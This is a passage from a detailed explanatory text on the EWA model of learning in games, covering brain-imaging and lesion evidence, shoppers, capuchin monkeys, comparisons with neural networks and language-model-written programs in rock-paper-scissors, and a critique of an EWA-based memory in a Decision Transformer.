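Brain imaging offers evidence on whether the two kinds of learning that EWA blends, reinforcement and belief learning, are separate in the brain. Zhu, Mathewson and Hsu (2012), in *Dissociable neural representations of reinforcement and belief prediction errors underlie strategic learning*, scanned people while they played the patent race, an investment contest against changing opponents. In each round, one player has 5 units and the other has 4. Whoever invests more wins a prize of 10, and neither player wins it if they tie. Both lose what they invest.

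Suppose the stronger player invests all 5 units and wins, ending the round with 10. If the opponent invested nothing, the player could have invested 1 unit and ended with 14. If the opponent invested 3, the best choice was 4 units, which would have left 11. Only a belief learner responds differently to these two rounds. A model can therefore use a player's history to calculate two prediction errors for every round, one for each kind of learning. A prediction error is the gap between the value a player expected and the actual value. The researchers can then look for brain areas whose activity follows each error.

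Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain known for its role in reward, followed both errors. Activity in the rostral anterior cingulate, towards the front of the brain, followed only the belief-based error, and it varied with how much each person relied on belief learning. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *It's not solitaire*, Mathewson says the team was a little surprised to find belief learning in the striatum.

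These results support EWA's main assumption, that the brain uses foregone payoffs as well as received ones. They don't show that players forecast their opponents, because belief learning is mathematically the same as fully reinforcing foregone payoffs. A "belief" signal in the cingulate could equally be a record of foregone payoffs. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) also note this equivalence in *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game*.

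Imaging also can't show whether a person needs a brain region to learn, since its activity might only reflect computations in other regions. The 2019 study tested this with six patients who had damage to the basal ganglia (the deeper structures that include the striatum), six who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, and 20 healthy people. Everyone played 80 rounds of the patent race against the recorded choices of real players, and another 80 in which they had to beat a hurdle set by a computer. The hurdles followed the pattern of real players' choices, but participants did not know this.

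Zhu and colleagues measured how well EWA, with δ included, accounted for each group's choices, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

| Group | Against people | Against the computer's hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Basal ganglia damage | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Orbitofrontal damage | 0.16 | 0.23 |

When playing against people, patients with basal ganglia damage responded to both the payoffs they received and the payoffs they missed, as healthy players did, and EWA described both groups better than choice reinforcement did. Against the hurdle, these patients did not respond reliably to either kind of payoff, while healthy participants responded only to what they received. So although activity in the striatum follows belief-based errors, people with damage there can still learn in a way that uses them. EWA never described the orbitofrontal group better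 than choice reinforcement did.

How much healthy players relied on missed payoffs therefore depended on what they believed they were playing against, although the numbers they faced followed the same pattern. An estimate of δ from the hurdle task would have been a poor guide to δ in the contest.

Brain injuries can give better evidence of cause than scans do, but the basal ganglia damage in these patients was only on one side, so the healthy side may have taken over. With only six patients, finding no difference from healthy players is also weak evidence that learning was intact. Zhu and colleagues sensibly compared how well the models fitted instead of comparing estimates of δ, because a parameter estimate means little when the model describes a group's choices badly.

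### Shoppers in the supermarket

In *A Parsimonious Model of Stockkeeping-Unit Choice* (2003), Ho and the marketing researcher Juin-Kuan Chong applied a version of EWA to shoppers' purchases. A stockkeeping unit is a specific product, such as one brand of detergent in one size. A shop may carry dozens in a category, so a model with a separate parameter for each would need many parameters. Ho and Chong instead let attraction build up for features such as brand and size, so that buying one product also makes similar ones more attractive. On about 130,000 purchases in 16 product categories, their model predicted choices better than an established marketing model, with fewer parameters.

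This is by far the largest data set in the EWA literature, and it records choices people made with their own money and for their own reasons. It is useful evidence that the approach can forecast, but much weaker evidence about learning. The records show what shoppers bought but not how much they liked it, so the modeller has to assume a payoff. Shoppers also don't find out what the other detergents would have been like.

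Repeat purchases can also be explained without learning. If half of all shoppers have a fixed taste for brand X and buy it nine times in ten, while the other half buy it one time in ten, then 82 per cent of those who bought X last week will buy it this week, against 18 per cent of those who didn't. A model that treats all shoppers alike will find strong reinforcement even though nobody's taste has changed, as it did with Ann and Ben, the imagined players with different memories. This doesn't matter to a retailer who only wants to forecast next week's sales, but one who plans to give away free samples must know whether trying a brand changes what people buy later. Purchase records alone can't show that, but an experiment that gave samples to shoppers at random could.

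### Monkeys and a difficult fruit

Barrett, McElreath and Perry's *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions in a wild primate* (2017) applies EWA to white-faced capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica. The researchers gave a wild group fruit that was new to most of its members and had seeds behind irritating hairs. They recorded which technique each monkey used to open the fruit, how long it took, and which other monkeys were near enough to watch.

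Each monkey has an attraction for each technique. The attraction moves towards the payoff from the monkey's own latest attempts, and faster openings count as higher payoffs. (In this paper φ is the weight on new experience, so a high φ means a short memory, the reverse of Camerer and Ho's usage.) The model adds social learning to EWA by making a monkey's probability of using a technique a weighted average of two probabilities, one from its own experience and one from what it has seen others do. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the weight on what others do.

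The social probability depends partly on how common a technique is. Suppose a monkey has seen eight openings with one technique and two with another. If it copies in proportion, the first technique has a probability of 80 per cent. The model raises each count to a power, f. With f = 2, the monkey conforms and the probability rises to 94 per cent. With f = 0.5, it gives the rare technique extra weight and the probability falls to 67 per cent. Other terms let a monkey favour techniques that worked quickly for the animals it watched, or give more weight to some individuals, such as older ones.

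Barrett and colleagues found that the techniques spread mainly because monkeys copied methods that gave good results, and copied older animals. They found no sign of conformity, and the monkeys gave rare techniques slightly more attention than their frequency warranted. Younger monkeys responded more than older ones both to what they saw and to their own results. The original EWA model has no terms for any of the social effects.

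Because the researchers supplied the fruit, they saw the early spread of the techniques, which most field studies miss. But they could not control which monkey watched which. Monkeys that spend time together may be similar in age, strength or skill, and may arrive at the same technique separately. A young monkey that adopts a fast method after watching an older one may have copied it or found it by trial and error. The model is used to estimate the contribution of each explanation from the order of events and the payoffs, so the estimates depend on having the right equation for how a monkey learns alone. Showing different techniques to different groups, as researchers can do with captive animals, would separate copying from discovery without relying on that equation.

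## EWA against neural networks and machine-written models, for people and language models

Most tests of EWA compare it with other short equations, so they cannot show how much predictable behaviour all of the equations miss. To estimate that, researchers compare EWA with models that assume much less about how people learn, such as neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers called weights. If one of these models predicts people's choices much better than EWA, people's play contains patterns that EWA leaves out.

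### A network that learns from regret

*Predicting Human Interactive Learning by Regret-Driven Neural Networks* (Marchiori and Warglien, 2008) was an early attempt to predict people's choices with very simple neural networks. It covered 21 games, each with a single equilibrium in which players randomise. The feedback that adjusted the networks depended on regret, the gap between what a player earned and what the best choice would have earned. In the nine-player game, someone who picks 7 when the median is 4 has a regret of 45 cents. Including regret in the feedback greatly improved the predictions.

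Regret depends on foregone payoffs, so this result supports EWA's main assumption. But according to Marchiori and Warglien (2011), the network predicted only about as accurately as an older fictitious play model, while reinforcement models predicted poorly. They see an advantage for networks when payoffs change during play. EWA handles such changes badly because it stores an attraction for each action, so after a change the player still relies on attractions built up under the old payoffs.

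### Fifteen opponents with habits

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Their human data came from an experiment by the psychologists Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents, or bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. At equilibrium both players choose at random, but all the bots followed patterns that a player could exploit.

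Seven bots followed a fixed rule, such as cycling from rock to scissors to paper, 90 per cent of the time. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next move and always played whatever would beat it.

EWA in its original form cannot learn to beat the bot that cycles. A player with δ = 1 and a very short memory chooses the move that beats the bot's last move, so after the bot plays rock, the player chooses paper and loses to scissors about nine times in ten. All three moves seem equally good to a player with a long memory, because the bot uses each a third of the time. A person who spots the cycle can win about nine rounds in ten.

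Wang and colleagues therefore extended EWA so that attractions depend on the last two rounds. Each round has nine possible combinations of moves, so two rounds have 81 possible histories, and the model keeps separate attractions for each. After each round, it updates only the attractions for the history that preceded that round's choice. It also keeps a second set of attractions for the opponent. Like sophisticated EWA, it combines what the player has learned with a reply to a forecast of the opponent's move.

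Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, had earlier given EWA a memory in a different way, by simulating self-tuning EWA players that learn attractions for whole strategies instead of single moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most common strategy was "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. This approach needs a list of strategies in advance, whereas the 81 histories cover any strategy that depends only on the last two rounds.

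### Programs written by a language model

Wang and colleagues compared the extended EWA with a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of past rounds, and with programs written by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve uses a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite a program, then scores the new version and uses good versions as starting points for more rewriting. The search started from a program that chose at random. The score rewarded accurate predictions and simple code, and each program could have at most ten adjustable parameters. The extended EWA also has ten: φ, δ, ρ and λ for each set of attractions, and two more for the mixing.

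The search used half of the games, and the final comparison used the other half. The best program predicted human choices better than the extended EWA and about as well as the network. Wang and colleagues also collected games from four language models. The programs beat the extended EWA on all four of these data sets and the network on three.

Matching the network is therefore not strong evidence that a model has found all the patterns in the data. The network was small, with at most 16 units in a layer, and it did worse than ten-parameter programs on some data sets. The results do show that the extended EWA misses patterns in people's play that a short program can describe.

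### What the human program contains

For each data set, Wang and colleagues interpreted the simplest program whose typical predicted probability was within 0.005 of the best program's. The program for people keeps a value for each move, which depends on the player's own last move and on a record of what the opponent has been playing.

| Part of the human program | Closest part of EWA |
|---|---|
| All values fade every round | φ, which makes every attraction fade |
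| The chosen move's value shifts towards the payoff received | Averaged choice reinforcement |
| A record of how often the opponent has played each move, with recent rounds counting more | Weighted fictitious play |
| Values depend on the player's own last move | None in the original; included in the extended version |
| A bonus for repeating the last move | None |
| Different learning rates for good and bad surprises | None |
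| Estimated values for a win, a tie and a loss | None; EWA uses the payoffs it is given |
| More random choices after a surprise | None; λ is fixed |

EWA was built from the same ideas as the first three parts, although the program combines them differently. The program uses its record of the opponent only to determine which stored values count most, and it does not use the rules of the game to work out what each move should earn.

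EWA has no counterpart to the bonus for repeating a move. A δ below 1 can imitate habit when payoffs are positive, but not after a loss. Suppose a player loses with rock against paper. EWA changes rock's score by −1, paper's by 0 and scissors' by 3δ, which favours switching. If the player repeats rock out of habit, EWA can account for the choice only as noise.

Xie's simulations showed that estimating how people value each outcome also matters. The program can learn from the data that a tie feels like a small loss, but the extended EWA has to treat it as zero.

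The program lacks EWA's distinguishing feature, because it never credits an unchosen move with what it would have earned (its foregone payoff). The programs for all four language models do update the values of unchosen moves. Many other programs predicted people's moves nearly as well, though, so the program's form does not show that people ignore foregone payoffs. If the typical probability is about 0.4, the permitted gap of 0.005 amounts to about 3.7 points of log-likelihood per 300-round game, or hundreds of points over the test data. The simplest program may therefore omit something that a statistical test would easily detect.

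### People who reason about the opponent's reasoning

Players can also think ahead in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players have mostly played rock. Someone who expects the opponent to continue plays paper. Someone who expects the opponent to reason this way and play paper chooses scissors. One more step of the same reasoning leads back to rock. EWA with δ = 1 can represent a player who takes the first step, but the original and self-tuning versions have no mechanism for the later steps.

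In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail and colleagues describe an experiment on this kind of reasoning. They analysed 184 people, who each played 40 rounds against each of three bots that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. The players thought their opponents were real people. The researchers fitted six models to each person, including EWA and self-tuning EWA.

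*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) introduced CHASE, the model that best described people. A CHASE player assigns a probability to each number of steps ahead the opponent might be reasoning, updates these probabilities after every round, and responds to the resulting forecast. With only one step of reasoning, CHASE reduces to fictitious play.

The analysis gave a probability of almost 1 that CHASE describes more people than any of its rivals. That probability measures confidence in the ranking, so it could be close to 1 even if CHASE predicted choices only slightly better than EWA. Other results suggest that people's reasoning about their opponents was limited. People adapted well to the simplest bot, partly to the middle one and not at all to the most sophisticated. Those who adapted correctly more often tended to score a little higher, but the relationship was not statistically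 significant after correction for multiple tests.

The comparison also left out sophisticated EWA. The experiment therefore shows that a model in which people respond only to the past does worse than one in which they also think ahead, as Camerer, Ho and Chong had already found.

Another game in the study, the inspection game, suggests how little there may be to predict. In it, 67 people played an employee who could work or shirk, against a computer employer that could inspect or not. In the best model, players think about how their own choices affect the opponent. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54.4 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for a model in which each person works at a constant rate and learns nothing. A learning model can therefore do best in a comparison like this without explaining much of what people do.

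### How the language models of 2025 played

Both studies gave the same games to language models available in 2025. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B in 20 games against each bot. The first three won more often than people did. Against the fixed bots, people eventually reached a similar win rate, but these models reached it much sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

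A possible reason is that the program for people records only how often the opponent plays each move, while the Gemini programs record how often each move follows each other move. The program for GPT 5.1 records what follows each pair of moves. Against a bot that cycles through the three moves, simple counts are equal and don't help predict the next move, but a record of which move follows which reveals the whole pattern.

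However, the language models had the advantage of seeing the full history of the game in each round's prompt, while people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. Some of the difference may therefore come from memory rather than from how they learn.

In the experiment by Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 earned more than people when playing rock-paper-scissors against bots, and its lead grew as the bots became more sophisticated. A model of reasoning several steps ahead described its play best. DeepSeek's chat model earned less than people. CHASE described its play best under ordinary instructions, but fictitious play described it best when the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's move before choosing. Neither version of EWA was the best description of any group. Unlike the human players, the language models saw the last ten rounds written out.

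Results like these go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of a ten-round version, in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

Learning within one game also differs from learning across many. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) had people and language-model agents play three games repeatedly, including Four in a Row and a small version of Othello. The agents used recent methods for improving with experience. People shifted fairly steadily from moves with an obvious immediate benefit to moves that were better in the long run, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often short-lived.

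Some researchers use EWA as a substitute for human players when they evaluate language models. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses self-tuning EWA as its baseline in the number-guessing contest. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) also uses it, with λ fixed at 2.39, a value from earlier guessing games. This is risky because EWA then has to generate whole games, which it did badly in the Bonn experiments.

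Language models can also predict people's choices directly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. One model in each pair had learned only to continue text, and the other had received further training to give answers that people approve of. The text-only model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, the further-trained models predicted better about four times as often as the text-only models, and their predictions were closer to equilibrium. This suggests that predicting choices in repeated games depends largely on capturing how people respond to what has already happened, for example by retaliating. The study compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't show how well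 they predict compared with EWA.

### What a better fit proves about how people learn

Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses, not as accounts of what happens in a player's head. One good reason for this caution is that many programs predict almost equally well, but there are others.

The machine-written programs are not fully independent of existing theory, because the instructions asked the language model to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and its training data included much of the literature. Nearly all the programs that modelled people well contained Q-learning, and most contained a model of the opponent. This may be because people learn that way, or because the language model had learned from the literature that researchers think they do.

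Another problem is that Wang and colleagues estimated one set of parameters for everybody, because most participants played only one game. Wilcox showed that this kind of pooling can make differences between people look like features of learning. If some people prefer rock, a pooled model will fit better with a bonus for repeating the last move, even if nobody has a habit of repeating. But differences between people are unlikely to fully explain the bonus, because the programs for both Gemini models also include it, and each of those data sets comes from a single model with fixed instructions.

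The programs have also not passed the test that self-tuning EWA failed. Wang and colleagues checked each program by giving it the real history of a game, one round at a time, and comparing the win rates of its choices with the real win rates. The two were close, but the program's choices never affected the history it was given in later rounds.

Sohail and colleagues found that, under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds of the inspection game. A reinforcement model predicted DeepSeek's next choice better than any rival model, but when the researchers used it to generate whole games, the simulated player worked in 66 per cent of rounds.

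### Are bots a fair test of EWA?

EWA's inventors mostly tested it on groups, or on players whose opponents changed, where players gain little by looking for one person's habits. In rock-paper-scissors against a single bot, finding the bot's habits is almost the only way to do well. The original model would have done badly here whether or not it describes people well elsewhere.

The extension makes the comparison fairer to EWA, but its design may still limit EWA's performance. With 81 histories and 300 rounds, each history comes up fewer than four times on average, which leaves little data to learn from. A memory of one round would need only nine histories, each coming up about 33 times, and would be enough to predict six of the seven fixed bots. People did no better than chance against the seventh bot.

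The extension also assumes that the opponent learns from payoffs, but the fixed bots do not. If a player has found the right response to a bot and keeps winning, the model forecasts that the losing bot will change its move, and so favors switching away from the response that works. Fitting can reduce the weight on this forecast to zero, but the model then has no separate representation of the opponent.

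Neither objection makes the original EWA adequate as a general account of learning in games. People often do face the same opponent repeatedly, and a single score per action cannot represent what a player learns by noticing that an opponent always plays scissors after rock. But the comparison cannot show how much a program would improve on EWA in the settings EWA was designed for, such as the median game or the guessing contest, where the other players have no fixed pattern to discover.

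## An EWA-inspired memory inside a Decision Transformer

Camerer and Ho built EWA to describe how people learn, but engineers might also want artificial agents to learn this way. Aref and Mandayam's EWA-VQ-ODT adds a memory based on EWA to the Online Decision Transformer (ODT), a neural network that controls simulated robots. VQ stands for vector quantization, which sorts continuous quantities into a few categories. Like other RL systems, EWA-VQ-ODT is judged by how much reward it collects.

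Aref and Mandayam define φ and δ differently from EWA, so from here on f is their system's forgetting rate and s is its reward weight.

### Staying after success, leaving after failure

Part of the motivation came from an experiment with people, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025). The study recruited software and IT workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Eighty of them completed a 40-round game in which they defended a simulated cloud system with six vulnerable points. In each round, the player chose one point to protect and an automated attacker chose one to attack, capturing the data there unless the player had protected it. The attacker was a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, which chose mostly at random at first and came to rely on what it had learned. Half the players also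 saw forecasts of the attacker's likely target.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) re-analysed results from the same 80 players. Players with forecasts chose the same point again 36 per cent of the time after a successful defence and 13 per cent after a failure. Players without forecasts did so 27 and 8 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 17 per cent. The difference between success and failure was far too large to be chance, and automated defenders in the same game showed no comparable difference. The forecasts had little effect on how much data players protected. Players who had them protected 85.9 per cent of the data by value and those without 85.3 per cent, a gap chance could easily produce, although the 2025 paper had presented the forecasts as a clear benefit.

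The 2025 paper explained the pattern with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Aref and Mandayam add that it also agrees with EWA, since successes reinforce an action and the attractions of other actions decay. It does, but it is weak evidence for EWA because it concerns only consecutive rounds, so a player who remembered nothing before the last round would show it too. *Bounded Reasoning* acknowledges that a habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss would explain the data equally well.

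The experiment could have tested EWA more directly. Players saw the payoff table and the attacker's choice after every round, so they could work out their foregone payoffs. After a failure, a player with a high δ and a short memory would tend to move to the point the attacker had just hit, while a player with δ = 0 would only move away from the point that had failed. Aref and colleagues report how often players left a point but not whether they moved to the one just attacked. They also did not fit a learning model to the 3,200 choices.

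### Control as sequence prediction

A Decision Transformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that predicts the next action instead of the next word. Its input is a record of the most recent steps, and each step contributes three items:

- the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come
- the state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints
- the action, such as the force applied by each motor

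The network learns from recorded episodes which actions tend to accompany high or low totals. In these episodes, the return-to-go at each step is the total reward the agent went on to collect. To use the trained network, an engineer sets the initial return-to-go to a high total, such as 3,600 points in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. If the first step earns 3 points, the return-to-go for the second step is 3,597.

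A network trained this way is limited by its recordings. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) added a second stage in which the agent practises after training on recorded data. The agent repeatedly plays a whole episode, adds it to a store of episodes in place of the oldest one, and trains on the store again. Practice episodes gradually replace the recordings in this store, as *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes.

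Two changes make practice useful. First, the agent draws each action at random from a bell-shaped distribution around its best guess, and a constraint during training discourages it from making that distribution too narrow, so it keeps trying variations. Second, the agent relabels each episode with the score it actually earned. Zheng and colleagues set the agent a target of 7,200 points on Hopper, twice what an expert earns. If it collects 900, they store the episode as an example of how to earn 900. Without relabelling, performance soon stalled at a poor level.

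EWA-VQ-ODT changes the network's attention mechanism, which determines how much each item in the record contributes to the prediction. For the item it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a list called a key for each item in the record. The better a key matches the query, the higher that item's attention score. The network then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same logit rule that turns attractions into choice probabilities in EWA, and averages the items' contents with those weights. With two items, equal scores give weights of 0.5 each, and a score difference of 1 gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

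The network can learn to recover any reward in the record by subtraction, because each return-to-go is the previous one minus the reward just received. The record therefore contains information about how particular actions turned out, although Aref and Mandayam argue that standard attention has no explicit memory of it. The network has no access to anything before the start of the record, which in their experiments covers 20 steps for Hopper and only five for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

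### From an action to a bias on attention

After every action, the added memory goes through four steps.

1. **Sort the action.** Hopper has three motors, so its action is three numbers between −1 and 1. A grid with three positions for each motor (−1, 0 and 1) gives 27 combinations, which Aref and Mandayam call codes. A lookup table assigns each action to a nearby code. For example, (0.9, −0.1, −0.7) goes to (1, 0, −1).
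2. **Fade every score.** Each code has one score, which starts at zero. With f = 0.05, every score loses 5 per cent of its value.
3. **Credit the reward.** With s = 0.8, the code just used gains 0.8 times the reward.
4. **Bias attention.** The network adds 0.05 times the code's new score to the attention score of that action whenever a later prediction draws on it.

Suppose an agent uses code A, then code B, then A again, and receives rewards of 1, −0.5 and 1.

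| Step | Code used | Reward | Score of A | Score of B | Bias on this step's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 2 | B | −0.5 | 0.76 | −0.40 | −0.020 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1.52 | −0.38 | 0.076 |

If the first two actions would otherwise receive equal attention, the bias changes the split to 51.5 and 48.5 per cent. The first action keeps its bias of 0.040 even after A's score rises to 1.52, because the formula uses each code's score at the time of the action.

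The effect grows with repetition. A code that earns a reward of 1 at every step approaches a score of 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Its bias is then 0.8, which multiplies an action's weight by 2.2 relative to an item with no bias. Aref and Mandayam prove that scores stay between −16 and 16 if rewards stay between −1 and 1.

In EWA, attractions determine choice probabilities, but in this memory they determine only how much a past action influences the next prediction. The network's trained weights determine whether that influence leads the agent to repeat the action, avoid it or do something else.

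### How much of EWA is left

In the notation of the earlier sections, the score of code j changes as follows:

Aⱼ(t) = (1 − f) × Aⱼ(t−1) + s × (the reward, if the agent used code j)

Apart from the factor s, this is cumulative choice reinforcement with decay, the edge of the EWA cube where δ = 0 and κ = 1. Here, φ from the original model equals 1 − f, or 0.95. Roth and Erev's variant with forgetting had the same form but a much lower forgetting rate.

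Attention depends on the factor s and the bias scale only through their product, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so an agent with s = 0.4 and a bias scale of 0.1 would behave identically.

Aref and Mandayam leave out foregone payoffs and the experience weight N(t) for practical reasons. The agent would need a model of the robot or extra runs of the simulator to know what another set of motor forces would have earned. They also argue that N(t) only rescales the scores, which the bias scale can absorb. That is true only once N(t) has settled. If scores were averages, as they are when κ = 0, N(t) would take around 60 steps to come close to its limit of 20. When it arrived, the first reward would count for about half of the average, whereas a running total builds up slowly from zero. The Walker2d episodes in their tests lasted about 100 steps, so N(t) would still have been changing for much of each one.

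As in averaged choice reinforcement, a frequently used action can outscore a better one. Aref and Mandayam show that the expected long-run score of a code is s × p × μ ÷ f, where p is how often the agent uses the code and μ is its average reward. A code used half the time, with an average reward of 0.4, ends up with a score of 3.2. A code with twice that average reward, used a tenth of the time, ends up with 1.28. Aref and Mandayam acknowledge that the method may reinforce frequent codes too strongly in Walker2d.

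More seriously, the scores ignore the state. In the nine-player game, players face the same situation in every round, so one attraction per number makes sense. A hopping robot must push hard against the ground at one moment and swing its leg forward at the next, and forces that suit one moment can be disastrous in the other. A single score for each code averages over these situations. The network receives the state as input and can learn to compensate, but then the useful knowledge is in the network's weights, not in the memory.

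The timing of credit is also crude, because the code gets only the reward from its own step. If a bad push makes the robot fall 15 steps later, the memory credits the push with whatever the robot earned when it pushed. The return-to-go handles delayed consequences better because it covers the rest of the episode.

### How long does the memory last?

At f = 0.05, a score halves in about 14 steps and falls to 5 per cent of its original value after 60. The scores can't last much longer than that, although Aref and Mandayam describe them as a persistent record of long-term success.

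Their first algorithm, which gives the update as pseudocode, also resets all scores to zero at the start of each trajectory, like an EWA player who forgets everything before each new game. The scores therefore carry nothing over between episodes, and any learning from one attempt to the next takes place in the network's weights.

The paper is less clear about what counts as a trajectory. The algorithm processes K actions, and K elsewhere means the number of steps in the network's record, but the appendix allows up to 1,000 steps per trajectory. If the scores cover the whole episode, they add information. Once they have settled, 77 per cent of the weight in a Walker2d score comes from steps before the five-step record, compared with 36 per cent for Hopper's 20-step record. If the algorithm runs only on the record, the scores just summarise rewards that the network can already recover. Their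 influence would also be weaker, because five steps with a reward of 1 give a bias of at most 0.18.

The equation and the pseudocode also use different rewards. In the equation, Aref and Mandayam centre and clip the rewards so that good outcomes raise a score and bad ones lower it, though they don't give the centre or the clipping limits. The pseudocode uses the raw reward. Both robots get a bonus for every step they stay upright, and Hopper earned about 2 points per step, judging by its average returns and episode lengths. With raw rewards, nearly every action therefore counts as a success. Even a fall wouldn't count against the actions before it, because those steps would still earn positive rewards and the scores would then reset for the next episode. This is an extreme case of how much the zero point of the payoffs matters when δ is below 1.

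### Codes for a robot with six motors

Sorting actions is harder for Walker2d, which has six motors, because three positions per motor would give 729 combinations. Aref and Mandayam's second algorithm uses two positions per motor, −1 and 1, which gives 64 codes, so a gentle push and a hard push in the same direction would get the same code. Their appendix instead gives three positions per motor, with only 27 of the 729 combinations used as codes.

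The algorithm numbers the combinations by counting in base 3, with one digit per motor, and keeps the first 27. Those numbers need only three digits, so the other three motors are at −1 in every code. These motors add the same amount to an action's distance from each code, so they don't affect which code is nearest. If the software combines the algorithm with the settings in the appendix, the memory ignores half of the robot's motors. The simulator lists the motors of one leg and then those of the other, so the scores would track only one leg.

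The software may not match either description. But the codes are very coarse under both, and under the second the scores seem unlikely to record which actions succeed.

### How far the bias can move attention

Aref and Mandayam prove a limit on how much the bias can disrupt the network. They measure the shift in attention by total variation, the share of attention that moves from some items to others. If no bias is larger than ε in either direction, the shift is at most tanh(ε), where tanh(x) is (e²ˣ − 1) ÷ (e²ˣ + 1). With rewards between −1 and 1, the bias can reach 0.8, so the limit is 0.66. On this bound alone, the memory could still redirect about two-thirds of the network's attention.

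The true limit is tanh(ε/2), or 0.38, and a short argument shows why. Take all the items that gain attention. Let P be their combined share before the bias and Q their share after it. The bias multiplies the unnormalised weight of each of these items by at most e^ε, and that of each other item by at least e^−ε. So the odds satisfy

Q ÷ (1 − Q) ≤ e^(2ε) × P ÷ (1 − P).

The shift is Q − P. For a given increase in odds, it is largest when P and Q are equally far from one half, which happens at P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^ε) and Q = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). Subtracting gives

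Q − P = (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

With ε = 0.8, in the worst case the bias raises a group of items from 31 to 69 per cent of the attention. This case can occur, so the limit cannot be smaller.

Aref and Mandayam's proof is valid, but it allows some items' weights to grow by a factor of e^(2ε), here about 5, while others shrink by the same factor. Both can't happen at once, because an item's weight can grow that much only if nearly all the attention starts on items with the lowest possible bias, and the weights of those items then hardly change.

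The sharper limit is a known result. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) derives it for probability distributions in general. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a short proof for the logit rule, and *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (2026) confirms that the limit can't be improved. In the general version, the shift is at most tanh of a quarter of the gap between the largest and smallest bias. If clipped rewards were never negative, the biases would run from 0 to 0.8 and the limit would fall to 0.20. If the software uses raw rewards, the limit is higher. An expert Hopper earns about 3.2 points per step, so its biases could range from 0 to about 2.6, and the limit would be 0.57.

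Aref and Mandayam say that their bound supports safe and stable use of the memory in transformers. The sharper version makes this claim a little more plausible, but both versions cover only a single calculation of attention weights. The network has four layers, each with four sets of attention weights, and a change in one layer affects the input to the next. Neither version limits how much the robot's actions change or shows whether the change improves them.

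### Two simulated robots

Aref and Mandayam tested the system on two tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for testing agents that learn from data. The Hopper recordings come from an agent that had reached about a third of expert performance. The Walker2d recordings are the practice history of an agent training up to a similar level. They compared EWA-VQ-ODT with one baseline, an ODT with the same network and training schedule. Each agent practised for ten iterations and played ten test episodes after every second iteration. The figures below average over these tests and over three seeds, separate runs with different random numbers.

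| | Walker2d, EWA-VQ-ODT | Walker2d, ODT | Hopper, EWA-VQ-ODT | Hopper, ODT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in test episodes | 167.1 | 82.4 | 1,343.9 | 1,254.8 |
| Variability of return | 155.3 | 57.4 | 307.9 | 403.3 |
| Length of test episodes, in steps | 134.5 | 87.4 | 680.6 | 629.0 |
| Variability of length | 70.1 | 16.2 | 162.3 | 187.2 |
| Return in practice episodes | 87.5 | 64.0 | 867.9 | 884.5 |

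On Walker2d the memory doubled the return but nearly tripled its variability. On Hopper it raised the return by 7 per cent and reduced its variability, though the practice episodes were slightly worse than the baseline's. Aref and Mandayam conclude that a memory of recent outcomes for each action is a useful inductive bias that speeds up early learning.

On the standard scale for these tasks, 0 is the return of a random agent and 100 that of an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these reference returns as −20 and 3,234 for Hopper and 1.6 and 4,592 for Walker2d. The doubled return on Walker2d is a rise from 1.8 to 3.6 on this scale. Both figures are low compared with the results Zheng and colleagues got with the original ODT over ten seeds.

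| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| EWA-VQ-ODT | 41.9 | 3.6 |
| ODT, as Aref and Mandayam trained it | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| ODT, original paper, recorded data only | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| ODT, original paper, after 200,000 steps of practice | 97.5 | 76.9 |

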